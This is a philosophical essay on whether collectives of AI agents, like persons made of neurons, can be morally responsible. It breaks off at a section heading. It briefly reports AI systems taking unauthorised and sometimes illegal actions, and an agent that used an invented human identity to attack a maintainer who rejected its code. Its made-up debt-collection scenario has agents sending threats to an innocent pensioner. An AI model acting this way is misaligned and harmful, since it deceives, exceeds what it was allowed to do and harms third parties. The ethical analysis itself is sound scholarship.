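# Persons made of neurons as a model for responsible collectives of AI agents

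## Responsibility, group agents and AI agents: the background

An agent is morally responsible for what it did if others can fittingly praise or blame it for that. Adult human beings are the standard case. Philosophers have debated for decades whether companies, courts and states can also be responsible, over and above the people in them. The debate now includes collectives that consist only of AI agents, which are software systems in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools. One argument, called the compositional argument, is that a person can be to blame although none of her neurons ever is, so perhaps a group can be to blame although none of its members is.

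Suppose a company gives five AI agents the job of collecting unpaid bills. They work from a shared folder. One matches names to debts, one looks up addresses, one writes fifty versions of each letter from mild to harsh, one keeps whichever versions have brought in the most money, and one sends them. Within weeks only threats go out. A pensioner who owes nothing, but has the same name as a debtor, receives eleven of them and pays out of fear. The agent that matched the names never opened a letter. The writing agent wrote the range of letters it was instructed to write, the selecting agent compared how much money the versions brought in, and the sending agent had no access to the accounts. Suppose also that the engineers tested the system with ordinary care. The pensioner has good reason to feel wronged, but none of the five agents seems an appropriate target for his anger.

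Real incidents raise the same difficulty. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) points to security incidents, reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI systems took unauthorised and in some cases illegal actions. Nobody has ascribed those actions to a particular agent, whether the company as a body or the developers who set up the tests. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses a single agent, running on the open-source system OpenClaw, that attacked a software maintainer after code it had submitted was rejected. The agent used an invented human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so the agent was the only known actor.

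Gaps of this kind are older than AI. In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy from top to bottom, but no individual was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks companies can be responsible, but he warns that the existence of a gap, and the fact that gaps are undesirable, don't show that a group fills it. If pedestrians converge by a freak coincidence and a stampede results, though nobody acted badly, there may be no responsibility to assign. To tell whether the pensioner's case is like the ferry or the stampede, we need an account of what makes anything a fit target of blame.

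### Causal responsibility, moral responsibility and its three senses

All five agents are causally responsible for the threats, as ice on a road is for a crash, because without each one's contribution the harm would change or disappear. Moral responsibility requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility*, to judge a person morally responsible is, roughly, to attribute certain powers and capacities to her and to see her behaviour as arising in the right way from her use of them. Someone who knocks over a child during an epileptic seizure causes the injury and has those powers in general, but the injury does not arise from her use of them.

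David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that there are three kinds of moral responsibility, and he built a theory on them in his book *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015). In his review of the book, Talbert (2016) explains what each kind assesses.

Attributability concerns character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. A psychopath who barely grasps why other people's pain should matter to him may still deserve disdain for his cruelty. Answerability concerns judgment. A person is answerable when others can sensibly ask why she did one thing rather than another, as a patient might ask a surgeon why she operated instead of waiting. This requires that she could see the reasons for the alternative. Accountability concerns regard for other people, and the fitting responses are anger and gratitude. A man who humiliates a friend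 on a whim may show nothing lasting about his character, but the friend's resentment is fitting because he had too little regard for her.

Shoemaker thinks a person can be responsible in some of these three senses but not others. On his view, some adults with mild intellectual disabilities are accountable without being answerable, because it may be inappropriate to criticize their moral judgment but still appropriate to demand that they feel what they have done. Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defends a unified account instead. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the distinction to describe the obligations of the person in charge of an AI agent, who owes an answer first and is exposed to blame only if that answer fails.

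Accountability is the sense of responsibility that is disputed for AI. A language model will give reasons for an output when asked, though they may not be good ones, and users talk freely about a model's character. Resentment is harder to justify. For Shoemaker, anger at a wrongdoer communicates a demand that he take up the injured person's point of view, so it fits only a target that can understand and meet that demand. Talbert doubts that all blame has this aim, since people blame the dead and hardened torturers who will never listen. If Talbert is right, the bar for machines is lower than Shoemaker sets it, but still substantial, because the anger Talbert describes responds to unjustifiable cruelty by an intelligent being and not merely to damage.

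Writers on governance also use "accountability" for an institutional relation. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) adopts a definition on which an agent is accountable to a forum, such as a regulator, if the forum can request information about its actions, discuss that information with it and sanction it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends similar ways for the state and third parties to hold a harmful AI agent itself to account, or its owner if one can be found. Such arrangements may be wise, but they do not settle the moral question of whether an agent deserves resentment, since a regulator can fine a firm that nobody has grounds to resent, and a dead person can deserve resentment even though no forum can act on it.

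### What makes an agent fit to be blamed

In 2007, Philip Pettit proposed three conditions for what he calls fitness to be held responsible, and List's work on groups builds on them. The agent must face a morally significant choice, one in which it could do something good or bad (value relevance). It must be able to judge whether the options are good or bad, which requires both understanding and access to the relevant facts (value judgment). And it must have the control to choose on the basis of that judgment (value sensitivity). An agent that entirely lacks the ability to judge, or to act on its judgment, is exempt from blame, while one that has only part of that ability may have an excuse. The sending agent in the debt case faced a morally significant choice about whether to send, but it did not have the accounts, so it could not have known that the pensioner owed nothing.

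Intentional agency is a more modest thing. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as an entity, within some environment, that meets three conditions:

- it has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs");
- it has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals");
- it can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

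List gives the example of going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. The definition doesn't specify what the entity is made of, so animals, robots and firms can all meet it. List allows that one can interpret even a thermostat as a very simple agent.

A group agent is an organised collective that meets the three conditions in its own right. Some philosophers, including Anthony Quinton, have held that talk of what a group believes is only a roundabout way of talking about its members. List replies that economists and political scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them, and that if an ascription is indispensable for explaining something, there is provisional reason to think it true. The argument covers only collectives whose behaviour cannot be explained without such ascriptions. It excludes the pedestrians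 in a street, and also workers who go on strike together, because the individual strikers remain the agents.

None of this is enough to meet Pettit's conditions. A fox represents where the hens are, wants to eat them and acts accordingly, but nobody blames it, because it cannot ask whether it ought to. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) makes the same point with toddlers and psychopaths, who are intentional agents in List's sense but whose blameworthiness remains an open question. The missing capacity is value judgment, since an agent can represent facts and have goals without being able to weigh the facts morally or judge the goals wrong.

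More control is not enough to make an agent responsible either. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, counts a system as having free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative courses of action open to it, and has causal control, meaning that its own beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. He finds it plausible that great apes meet all three conditions, but adds that responsibility needs a richer kind of agency, which includes the capacity for moral cognition.

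### AI agents and ways of joining them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a task, so that it can act over many steps. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the agent as a software "wrapper" around the model. The wrapper sends the model text that states the task, and the model returns text that includes instructions for tools, such as a web search or a program that sends mail. The wrapper accepts or refuses those instructions and activates the tools. In a typical loop, the results then go back to the model with any notes held in memory, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Causal responsibility is therefore spread across the parts of even a single agent. In the paper's scheme, the wrapper is responsible for accepting what the model recommends, and the tools are responsible for granting the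 access that the wrapper requests.

An AI collective is several such agents whose actions depend on one another's messages, outputs or shared files. In the simplest arrangement, a coordinator agent splits a task among helpers and assembles what they send back. A helper may see only its own part, and the coordinator may see only the helpers' summaries. In a voting arrangement, several agents answer the same question separately, and a fixed rule, such as majority vote, turns their answers into one output, which some of them may have voted against. Agents can also read and write to a shared folder or message board, each acting on what it finds there. The five debt collectors do this, and no part of their system decides for the whole. Builders can combine the three arrangements, for example by letting a coordinator's helpers post to a message board.

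This kind of dependence makes a collective. Whether the collective is also a group agent, with its own goals and representations, depends on how its parts are organized.

### Is a single AI agent responsible?

Many recent writers answer no, but for different reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sorts the literature into two camps. The accommodating camp holds that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent if its functional organisation were complex enough. The sceptical camp holds that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

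Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes the most explicit recent argument against treating language models as responsible agents. He argues that responsibility requires the ability to take on commitments. To do that, an agent needs states that are about something for the agent itself ("intrinsic intentionality"), and it must be able to take its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake made by the thermometer. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. A model computes probabilities for the next word fragment and picks one, often with some randomness, which he argues is not choice. He thinks this also applies to models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, because the same procedure produces each step.

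Parts of this argument are weak. Keshet describes training as predicting human text, without sampling, but that is only the first stage of current practice. Developers then sample the model's own outputs, score them and reinforce the better ones. More seriously, a complete low-level description of a system does not rule out agency at a higher level. List makes this reply in his paper on free will, where he notes that describing a person's neurons does not show that she lacks beliefs or makes no choices. He also cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a language model might develop belief-like states because they help it predict text. Keshet can accept all of this and still object that such states mean nothing to the model. The remaining disagreement is whether a state that functions as a belief is a belief.

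Schmitz and Bryson (2025) start from institutions in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They argue that anything that takes part in a system of responsibility must respond to penalties, and that people do so partly because they can suffer. People mind losing years to prison, or rank at work. Schmitz and Bryson regard an AI system as an artifact without moral status of its own. If nobody seems responsible for what it does, they think somebody designed the arrangement badly. They would presumably say of the debt collectors that a system with no human answerable for its letters was never built with ordinary care, and that is a strong reply. Their argument from penalties is less secure as an argument about blame in Shoemaker's sense, since a man who does not fear prison is no less blameworthy for that.

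Fourie thinks the threshold for moral agency is so high that probably no AI technology meets it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) locates the difficulty more precisely by separating moral competence, the capacity to identify and evaluate what matters morally, from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. Unlike the fox, a language model will very likely give a sensible answer when asked whether it is wrong to send a frightening letter to a man who owes nothing. It remains open whether producing that answer amounts to making the judgment, and whether the judgment would govern what the model does when it has a mail tool.

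Few writers claim outright that today's AI agents are responsible. List leaves open whether any current system has free will and thinks AI systems may eventually become candidates for responsibility. Frank Martela, in a 2025 paper that List discusses, argues that agents built on language models already have what he calls functional free will, but this is at most one condition for responsibility. The blogger timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, favours treating models as responsible to a degree that varies with their capacity for moral reasoning, partly because he expects this to lead them to make better choices.

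That last reason concerns the effects of blame, which cannot show that blame is deserved. Altehenger and Menges find some reason to blame AI systems, since blame can still have useful effects such as changing future behaviour, but they treat blameworthiness as a separate question. Studies of public opinion also settle little about blameworthiness, because they measure how people perceive machines. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) drew on 36 studies and found that human-like behaviour, among other things, leads people to perceive moral agency in machines.

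Whether a collective can do better than a single agent depends on why the single agent falls short. The debt collectors fell short partly because they lacked information, and a better arrangement of the same five agents could have put the accounts, the letters and the power to stop the letters in one place. Keshet gives a different reason, that nothing means anything to a single agent. If so, it is hard to see how adding four more would help, although nothing means anything to a single neuron either.

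## The argument from neurons to groups, premise by premise

A neuron fires or stays silent depending on the signals that reach it. It cannot tell a threat from a love letter, and it would be absurd to resent it for helping to produce either. Yet a person's brain consists of such cells, and when she writes a threat it can be right to resent her. The compositional argument begins there:

1. Some persons are morally responsible for some of what they do.
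2. A person consists of neurons, and thinks and acts by means of them.
3. No neuron is morally responsible for anything.
4. So a whole can be morally responsible although none of its parts is.

An argument that stops at line 4 is the modest version. It concludes nothing about groups, but it refutes a general principle that people often bring against group responsibility: no responsible whole without responsible parts. The ambitious version goes on:

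5. There could be groups whose members are not responsible for anything, but whose organisation makes the groups resemble persons in every respect that makes persons responsible.
6. Whatever resembles responsible persons in all those respects is responsible too.
7. So suitably organised groups could be responsible although none of their members is.

Even line 7 is only about what could exist. To blame the five debt-collecting agents as a group, the pensioner would also have to show that their shared folder and their rule for keeping the most profitable letters amount to the right kind of organisation.

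### From Hume's commonwealth to "responsible" neurons

The comparison is older than the discovery of neurons. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume compared the soul to a republic, which can remain the same republic while its citizens, and even its laws, change. He wanted to explain how someone stays the same person over time, and the parts he had in mind were experiences.

Vinit Haksar applies this to blame in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral agents* (1998). On Hume's view, we can blame someone for misery she caused if it came from her character and not from an accident, even if no deeper self endures beneath her experiences. But groups can have lasting character traits too, so if a person is related to her experiences as a republic is to its citizens, she is accountable in much the same sense as a collective is. Haksar thinks Hume did not notice this implication.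 A follower of Kant, who thinks responsibility requires an enduring self, would instead conclude that Hume's person is no more fit for blame than a republic.

Baddorf (2016) gives the version with neurons in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, when he describes the view he opposes. He writes that its defenders think a collective's responsibility is no more reducible to that of individuals "than your responsibility is reducible to 'responsible' neurons". He puts "responsible" in quotation marks because a neuron can be responsible for something only as a cause. Baddorf objects that collectives lack consciousness, but this objection doesn't affect the modest version.

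He refers to Kendy Hess's *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (2013) for a defence of the view. Hess is responding to the worry that corporations are puppets of outside forces. On her account, people constitute a corporation when they are able and disposed to coordinate their actions in line with a "rational point of view", a set of commitments that need not belong to any one of them. They need not intend to serve those commitments, or even know that they do. The same people could exist without constituting a corporation, so whether they constitute one depends on how they are arranged. In a note, Hess grants that there is more to her deliberating than the simple firing of neurons, but she does not pursue the point. The ambitious version of the argument needs an account of what more there is, because a group would need it too.

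### Why one counterexample is enough

The principle at issue is that every responsible whole has at least one responsible part. A single responsible person with no responsible parts refutes it, just as the number two refutes the claim that every prime number is odd. This is true however unusual persons are, and even if nothing else resembles them.

"Part" needs a fairly specific meaning here, because all of a woman except her left thumb is a part of her, and that part might look like a responsible being. The principle should therefore be that however one divides a responsible whole into working components, at least one of them is responsible. Even without considering neurons, this version leads to a regress. The responsible component would need a responsible component of its own, and so on down, so nobody could be responsible unless some particle were.

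A critic can retreat to a narrower principle, that a group can be responsible only if it has responsible members. The example of neurons does not refute this, because a person is not a group of neurons in the way a board is a group of directors. Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, gives a reason for treating the two differently. He regards conscious beings as the basic units of social explanation because none of their parts is conscious or has beliefs and intentions, whereas the members of a group do have beliefs and intentions. Botting allows that these might first appear at the level of the person, out of merely physical parts. But once they exist at that level, he argues, a belief or intention ascribed to something larger belongs to it only metaphorically if it depends entirely on the members.

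Botting can therefore accept the modest version and reject the ambitious one, but his reason for rejecting it depends on the members having beliefs and intentions of their own. If Keshet is right that nothing means anything to a language model, AI agents have no beliefs or intentions from which a collective's could derive. In that respect, a collective of AI agents would be more like a brain than a board of directors is, and the likeness would be closer the less mind one attributes to the agents. This would remove Botting's particular reason for denying that the collective has beliefs, but it would not show that the collective has them, since a heap of gravel also has mindless parts.

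List gives a reason for doubt even about human groups. A person's visual cortex, cerebellum and muscles all contribute to what she does, but she is the agent and they are not. He points out that if a system that was itself an agent took over the work of her cerebellum, it would still not follow that anyone else performed her actions. So a whole can have an agent among its parts and still be an agent. But this is an easy case, because it replaces one organ in someone everybody already counts as an agent, while a firm consists entirely of agents.

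### Composition and division

The fallacy of composition is inferring that a whole has a property merely because each of its parts has it, such as concluding that a wall weighs two kilos because each of its bricks does. The fallacy of division is the reverse, such as concluding that a bank's clerks are two hundred years old because the bank is. Some inferences of this kind are good, depending on the property. For example, if every tile in a floor is ceramic, so is the floor.

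*If You Tickle Us* (Hess 2013) uses the example of Mitt Romney's remark, made while he was opposing higher corporate taxes, that corporations are people. Hess reads him as reasoning that because people make up a corporation, whatever harms it harms them. She calls this a modern version of the fallacy of composition, but inferring that the members are harmed because the corporation is harmed is, strictly, the fallacy of division. Composition would be inferring that a corporation is a person because it consists of persons.

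It can be deadly to infer, by division, that each member of a guilty group is guilty. Haksar describes how, during the partition of India, groups of Hindus attacked Muslims for what other Muslims had done in another part of the country, and Muslims did the same to Hindus. The attackers blamed a whole community for what some of its members had done, and then blamed everyone in it. Likewise, if a collective of AI agents were to blame for something, it would not follow that any one of its agents was.

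Despite its name, the compositional argument does not commit the fallacy of composition. Its modest version blocks one instance of that fallacy, the inference from "no member is responsible" to "the group is not responsible". In a passage that List quotes, Virginia Held suggested in 1970 why this inference might fail. A random collection of three people is just those three people, so if the collection is responsible, each of them seems to be too. But a full description of an organised group must include how its members make decisions, and what is true of the members together with their decision method need not be true of the members themselves.

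The ambitious version can lead to a different mistake, which is to infer that a given whole has a property its parts lack because some other wholes have that property without their parts having it. Water is liquid although no single molecule of it is. This shows that a liquid doesn't need liquid parts, but it isn't evidence that a block of granite is liquid.

### Do unfree neurons make unfree persons?

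The comparison with neurons can also be used to argue against responsibility. In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that nobody has free will and that nobody deserves blame. He challenges believers in free will to find a neuron whose firing owed nothing to the neurons before it, or to the person's hormones, childhood and genes. Without further premises, it would be a fallacy of composition to conclude from this that no person is free because no neuron is free and a person's decisions consist of the activity of neurons. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can speak Portuguese, because no neuron can.

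Sapolsky has other reasons besides the short argument. He thinks that a whole person's behaviour, not only each cell's, follows from a biology and an environment that she did not choose. He also denies that complexity changes this, because a neuron does not become an uncaused cause by interacting with many others.

List, in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), agrees that it does not. He replies that freedom, like belief, belongs to agents, and that we should look for it at the level at which we describe them as agents. The central step is that many different brain states can realise the same state of mind. Suppose that two brain states, *b*₁ and *b*₂, both realise the state of mind of a woman who wants money, knows that threats are wrong and has not decided whether to send the letter. Suppose also that the laws of nature lead from *b*₁ only to a state in which she sends it, and from *b*₂ only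 to a state in which she tears it up. Each brain state then has exactly one possible successor, but her state of mind has two, since it is compatible with either outcome. So determinism at the level of neurons does not entail determinism at the level of persons.

A sceptic will object that she is in fact in either *b*₁ or *b*₂, and that the second possibility exists only for someone who does not know which. List answers that if we cannot explain what people do without describing their states of mind, then the possibilities those descriptions leave open are as real as the states of mind themselves. He has a good case if "she could have done otherwise" means that she could have done so with the same beliefs, desires and options, which is more likely to be what people who blame her have in mind. He has not shown that she could have done otherwise with every particle in the same place. Even on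 the first meaning, he has shown only that facts about neurons do not rule freedom out, which does not settle whether she deserves to suffer for a character she did not choose.

Sapolsky himself rejects the first premise of the compositional argument. If no person is responsible, persons cannot serve as the counterexample, and there is little point in asking about groups. But sceptics about free will often deny less than Sapolsky does. Baddorf notes that Derk Pereboom, a leading sceptic, is concerned with angry and sometimes vindictive responses to wrongdoing, and does not deny that some judgments are good and others bad. In Shoemaker's terms, a person might then be answerable without being accountable. The modest version still holds for answerability, because no neuron is answerable for a judgment.

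### Is a person made of neurons?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker would object to the second premise. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they hold that a human being thinks, decides and acts, but her brain does none of these things. Similarly, a woman uses her leg muscles to walk, but the muscles do not go for a walk. Bennett and Hacker call ascribing decisions to a brain the mereological fallacy, the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole.

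This supports the premise that no neuron is responsible, since on their view not even an entire brain is. It also means that the second premise misdescribes a person, who is a living body with bones, glands and skin as well as a nervous system. We can repair the premise by saying that a person consists of many kinds of cells. None of these cells is responsible for anything, so line 4 still follows. Line 4 would also follow if a person extended beyond her skin. Baddorf discusses the example of Otto, who has a poor memory and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. Some philosophers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind, but it isn't responsible for anything either.

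Other people are a harder case, because they are themselves responsible. Haksar observes that we tell small children what they ought to do before they are full moral agents, and that children acquire moral sentiments partly by joining in such talk. A person needs parents and teachers to become responsible, but they are not parts of the whole that is responsible for her actions, just as a tree needs soil to grow but soil is not part of the tree. If they were parts of that whole, it would have responsible parts and would no longer serve as a counterexample.

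The modest version therefore still holds when we replace the brain with a body in a social world, but the ambitious version becomes harder to defend. A group would need only the right connections if persons were responsible purely because of how their neurons are connected. But if persons are responsible partly because they have bodies that others can hurt and grew up among people who held them to what they said, a group might need equivalents of both the vulnerable body and the upbringing.

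One way of rejecting the second premise does defeat the whole argument. Someone who believes a person is a soul without parts will say that the responsible thing was never composed of anything. According to *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, Ishtiyaque Haji considers requiring a free agent to be a substance, capable of causing things in its own right, and rules out groups on the grounds that no collective is a substance. Hess is not certain that corporations fail this test on her account. But if the test requires a soul, no arrangement of members or neurons could pass it.

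### What has to be similar

Lines 5 and 6 refer to "every respect that makes persons responsible" without naming any. List would name the conditions he adapts from Pettit (moral judgment, access to the relevant facts, and control), and he thinks an intentional agent that meets them needs nothing more to be responsible. He sees no reason in principle why a company could not have procedures that meet these conditions, and he thinks the law could refuse to license powerful organisations without such procedures. If these are the right conditions, whether line 5 holds depends largely on how the group is designed.

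Haksar's Kantian has a longer list of requirements, including an inner life that does not reduce to the inner lives of the members. Haksar remarks that even if it would be fair for Stalin to suffer in another world for what he did, God could not send the International Monetary Fund to hell, because it cannot suffer as a collective. We may still say that the Fund ought to help poorer countries more, just as we tell a two-year-old not to kill, but on the Kantian view neither deserves to suffer for failing to comply.

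The length of the list affects lines 5 and 6 in opposite ways. If the list is short, it is easy to imagine a group that meets every requirement, but reasonable to doubt that meeting them is enough. As the list grows, there is less reason for doubt, but fewer groups qualify, and none can if the list includes "consists of one living human body". The comparison with neurons cannot settle how long the list should be, because line 4 establishes only that "has responsible parts" is not on it.

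### Innocent members and incapable members

Defenders of group responsibility usually look for evidence in companies and committees, where it matters a great deal why the members are not responsible. A member may be capable of responsibility but innocent in a particular case because she did nothing wrong or had a good excuse, whereas a neuron is incapable of responsibility.

In 1979 an Air New Zealand flight from Auckland to McMurdo Station in Antarctica crashed into Mount Erebus, killing everyone on board. Baddorf, who takes the example from a 1995 article by J. Phillips, reports that someone had changed the autopilot's route, and that the pilot would almost certainly have avoided the mountain if he had known. The airline normally told pilots about such changes orally and informally, shortly before take-off, but nobody told this pilot. Investigators found that telling him was no particular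 person's job, that other airlines relied on equally informal arrangements, and that neither the staff on duty nor the system's designers could fairly be held responsible. New Zealand's two official inquiries in fact disagreed about whether the crew or the airline was at fault. But if Baddorf's account is right, the airline may have been to blame even though nobody in it was.

Joel Feinberg called this possibility the "collective but nondistributive fault of the group itself", a phrase quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*. David Copp and Kirk Ludwig disagree about it. In a 2007 paper, Copp argued that a group can be to blame for an act when none of its members is. Botting describes a weak and a strong form of this thesis. In the weak form, there is a moral case against at least one member, but an excuse or a justification defeats it, while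 nothing defeats the case against the group. In the strong form, there is not even a defeated case against any member.

Copp asks us to imagine that kidnappers hold a prime minister at gunpoint and demand that she release a dangerous prisoner. Only she has the authority to do this, and when she does, the government has released the prisoner. Copp thinks that fear for her life excuses her but that the government has no such excuse, so he blames the government and not her. Seumas Miller replies that no other member of the government could have known about or prevented the release, so they are not responsible, and therefore the government is not. Botting objects that this assumes what is in dispute. He is right, because without further support Miller is inferring that the group is not responsible just from the fact that its members are not. Ludwig (2007), in *The argument from normative autonomy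 for collective agents*, denies that we need to blame a group at all. According to Botting, Ludwig thinks the prime minister is to blame, because anyone who freely takes that office accepts that its duties come before their own safety, though there may be no point in punishing her.

Copp's next case is a prison board that votes down a plan for better security. The three members who vote against it each have a good private reason. A riot follows, and people are hurt. Copp excuses the three members and blames the board. Ludwig asks what we would say if one of them, Ted, had been the only member. It would be odd to excuse Ted but blame a board made up only of him. Botting answers for Copp that Ted's private reason was never the board's reason, however few people sit on it. That is consistent, but once Ted is excused, there is little left to resent in a board of one.

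Copp's argument for the strong form relies on a committee that must decide whether a university should give a lecturer a permanent post. The lecturer has to excel in research, teaching and service, and the three members judge him as follows.

| | Research | Teaching | Service | Grant the post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | no | no |
| Second member | yes | no | yes | no |
| Third member | no | yes | yes | no |
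| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

The candidate hears that he excels in all three areas, and then that the committee has rejected him. Copp thinks this is unfair and that the university is to blame. He stipulates that the people who designed the procedure could not reasonably have foreseen the problem, so they are not to blame. Ludwig replies that if none of them could have foreseen it, the university could not have foreseen it either, and is excused too. It may still owe the candidate redress, and we may mistake that obligation for blame. Botting thinks the claim about foresight again assumes that a group's excuses must match its members'. But he doubts that the university is to blame, and he rejects the strong form. Copp replied to Ludwig and Miller in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012).

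The point about redress is the best argument for Ludwig's view, and it applies to the Erebus crash too. An airline can owe the families of the dead large sums without being an appropriate target for their anger.

Even if Copp is right about every one of these cases, they don't support line 5, because the prime minister, the board, the committee and the airline's staff are all competent adults. A company considers whether a practice is wrong through managers who can consider this themselves. An airline can adopt a rule that pilots must be told of every change of route because someone there understands that people die when a plane hits a mountain. People would also operate List's procedures for moral judgment. In a group of incapable members, no member could supply this understanding, so it would have to come from the way the members are joined. Companies are not an example of this. Apart from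 persons themselves, the usual candidates are colonies of ants and bees.

The five debt collectors could belong on either side of this line, depending on whether a language model can judge that it is wrong to frighten a man who owes nothing. If one can, the sending agent, which never saw the accounts, is in much the same position as the staff who did not know that it was their job to warn the pilot. Copp's cases are then a precedent for the agents, whatever those cases turn out to establish. If no language model can make such a judgment, the agents are incapable, and no verdict about prime ministers or airlines transfers to them.

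## Whether the right organisation is enough without consciousness

Functionalists think that a group could be capable of moral judgment because of how it is organised, even if none of its members is. They define a mental state by the job it does in a system. The belief that it is raining, for instance, typically arises when someone sees wet windows, and it leads her to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. Neurons can do that job, but so could silicon chips, or clerks who pass each other notes. If everything that makes a person responsible can be defined by the job it does, a group with the right organisation will be responsible too.

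But people also feel things. When a woman realises that she has frightened a harmless old man, the realisation feels unpleasant to her. Philosophers call having such felt experiences phenomenal consciousness. If organisation alone does not produce these feelings, and blame is fitting only for those who can have them, then the ambitious version of the compositional argument faces a serious problem.

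### Guilt in a chemical company

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, apply functionalism to responsibility. They describe each capacity by what it does, argue that responsibility requires only that function, and then show that a company can have something that performs it. They do this first for beliefs, desires and free action, and then for guilt, which is harder because many people think of guilt as a feeling.

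On Björnsson and Hess's account, someone who feels guilty believes that she is to blame for something bad because she lacked proper regard for others. Her attention stays on what she did. She regrets it, puts up with treatment that she would otherwise find disrespectful, compensates the victim and changes her ways. She does at least some of this directly, not because she has calculated that contrition will benefit her. Guilt therefore gives her a motive that does not depend on fear of sanctions, and it keeps her attending to moral considerations when other matters compete. Björnsson and Hess see no reason why the way guilt feels should also matter if something else can supply the motive and the attention. They call such a substitute a "moral equivalent" of guilt, and leave open whether it is guilt in the full sense.

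For the third step they imagine Acme, a small manufacturer of industrial chemicals. A competitor, B-Corp, publicly accuses Acme of polluting a river. A quick investigation finds that a new production line lacks some safety measures and has used too much solvent. Acme's board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. The company then reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts preparing to clean up the river. Employees become more careful, colleagues encourage them, and the new habits last. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false, because they act on the company's position, not their own. Acme's response need not be calculated either. It may apologise simply because its policy is to apologise when it has done harm, just as a person may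 apologise without first asking what she will gain.

An angry victim may still want the wrongdoer to hurt. Björnsson and Hess deny that this is strictly necessary, but they offer a substitute for pain. A company that tries to change its values comes into conflict with its old habits and commitments, and it is motivated to avoid such conflict. This substitute is weak, because a firm that replaces its accounting software also goes through disruption it would rather avoid. Acme's disruption has a better cause, but that may not satisfy someone who wanted Acme to suffer.

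Suppose the pensioner tells the five debt collectors in a reply that he owes nothing. To have the equivalent of guilt, their system would have to check his claim against the accounts, register that it had wronged him, repay him, and stop sending threats even if they still brought in the most money. But none of the five agents reads replies, and the selecting agent would drop the threats only if complaints reduced income. That is the strategic motive guilt is supposed to replace.

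A builder could add the missing parts, but Acme also has employees who tell it how a wrongdoer ought to respond, and it can promote people who understand guilt especially well. Björnsson and Hess think a company can use its members' minds in this way and still be an agent in its own right. They also accept that a company's guilt would normally go deeper if its employees shared it. So Acme shows how a company could be guilty without guilty employees, but its members, like the airline's, are capable of guilt.

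### Would a nation organised like a brain feel anything?

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the government of China persuading a billion citizens to imitate a human mind for an hour. Each citizen has a two-way radio, linked to other citizens and to an artificial body, and simple instructions about which signals to send in response to which others. In a common version, each citizen does the work of one neuron. If functionalism is true of feelings, the whole system should be in pain when someone hits the artificial body. Block doubted that the system would have any feelings beyond those of the individual citizens.

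One reply is that intuition would also lead us to deny that brains have feelings. Nobody who watched single cells exchange chemicals would guess that someone had a headache, so our failure to find a feeling by looking at citizens with radios is weak evidence that there is none. But we know from our own case that brains produce feelings, and we don't know this about nations.

AI agents could replace the citizens without affecting the example, since the citizens only have to follow instructions. If Block's doubt is justified, a collective of AI agents could copy a responsible person's organisation exactly and still feel nothing. Otherwise, the collective would have feelings even though none of its members did. The example assumes a perfect copy of a mind's organisation, and five agents with a shared folder are far from being one.

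Eric Schwitzgebel applies the question to a real nation in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists believe everything is physical, so they have to explain consciousness by how matter is arranged and what it does. They usually mention complex exchanges of information, flexible responses to the environment and some self-monitoring. The United States has all of these. Its people exchange enormous amounts of information, and it responds to threats, counts its own population and states its own positions.

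Two objections to the idea that the United States is conscious are that it is spread out in space and that it has people as parts. Schwitzgebel answers by imagining two alien species, one with a brain distributed over detachable limbs that communicate by light, and another with millions of insects in its head instead of neurons. If such aliens talked and behaved intelligently, we would probably think they were conscious, so he argues that it would be prejudice to rule out the United States on either ground. As Baddorf notes, Schwitzgebel does not commit to materialism, and a reader who finds a conscious United States absurd can take that as a reason to doubt materialism.

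If Schwitzgebel is right, an AI collective could be conscious even if its agents ran on separate machines and individually felt nothing. It would need to process information and monitor itself on roughly the scale of an animal or a country. People would then have to worry about harming it as well as whether to blame it.

### Integrated information

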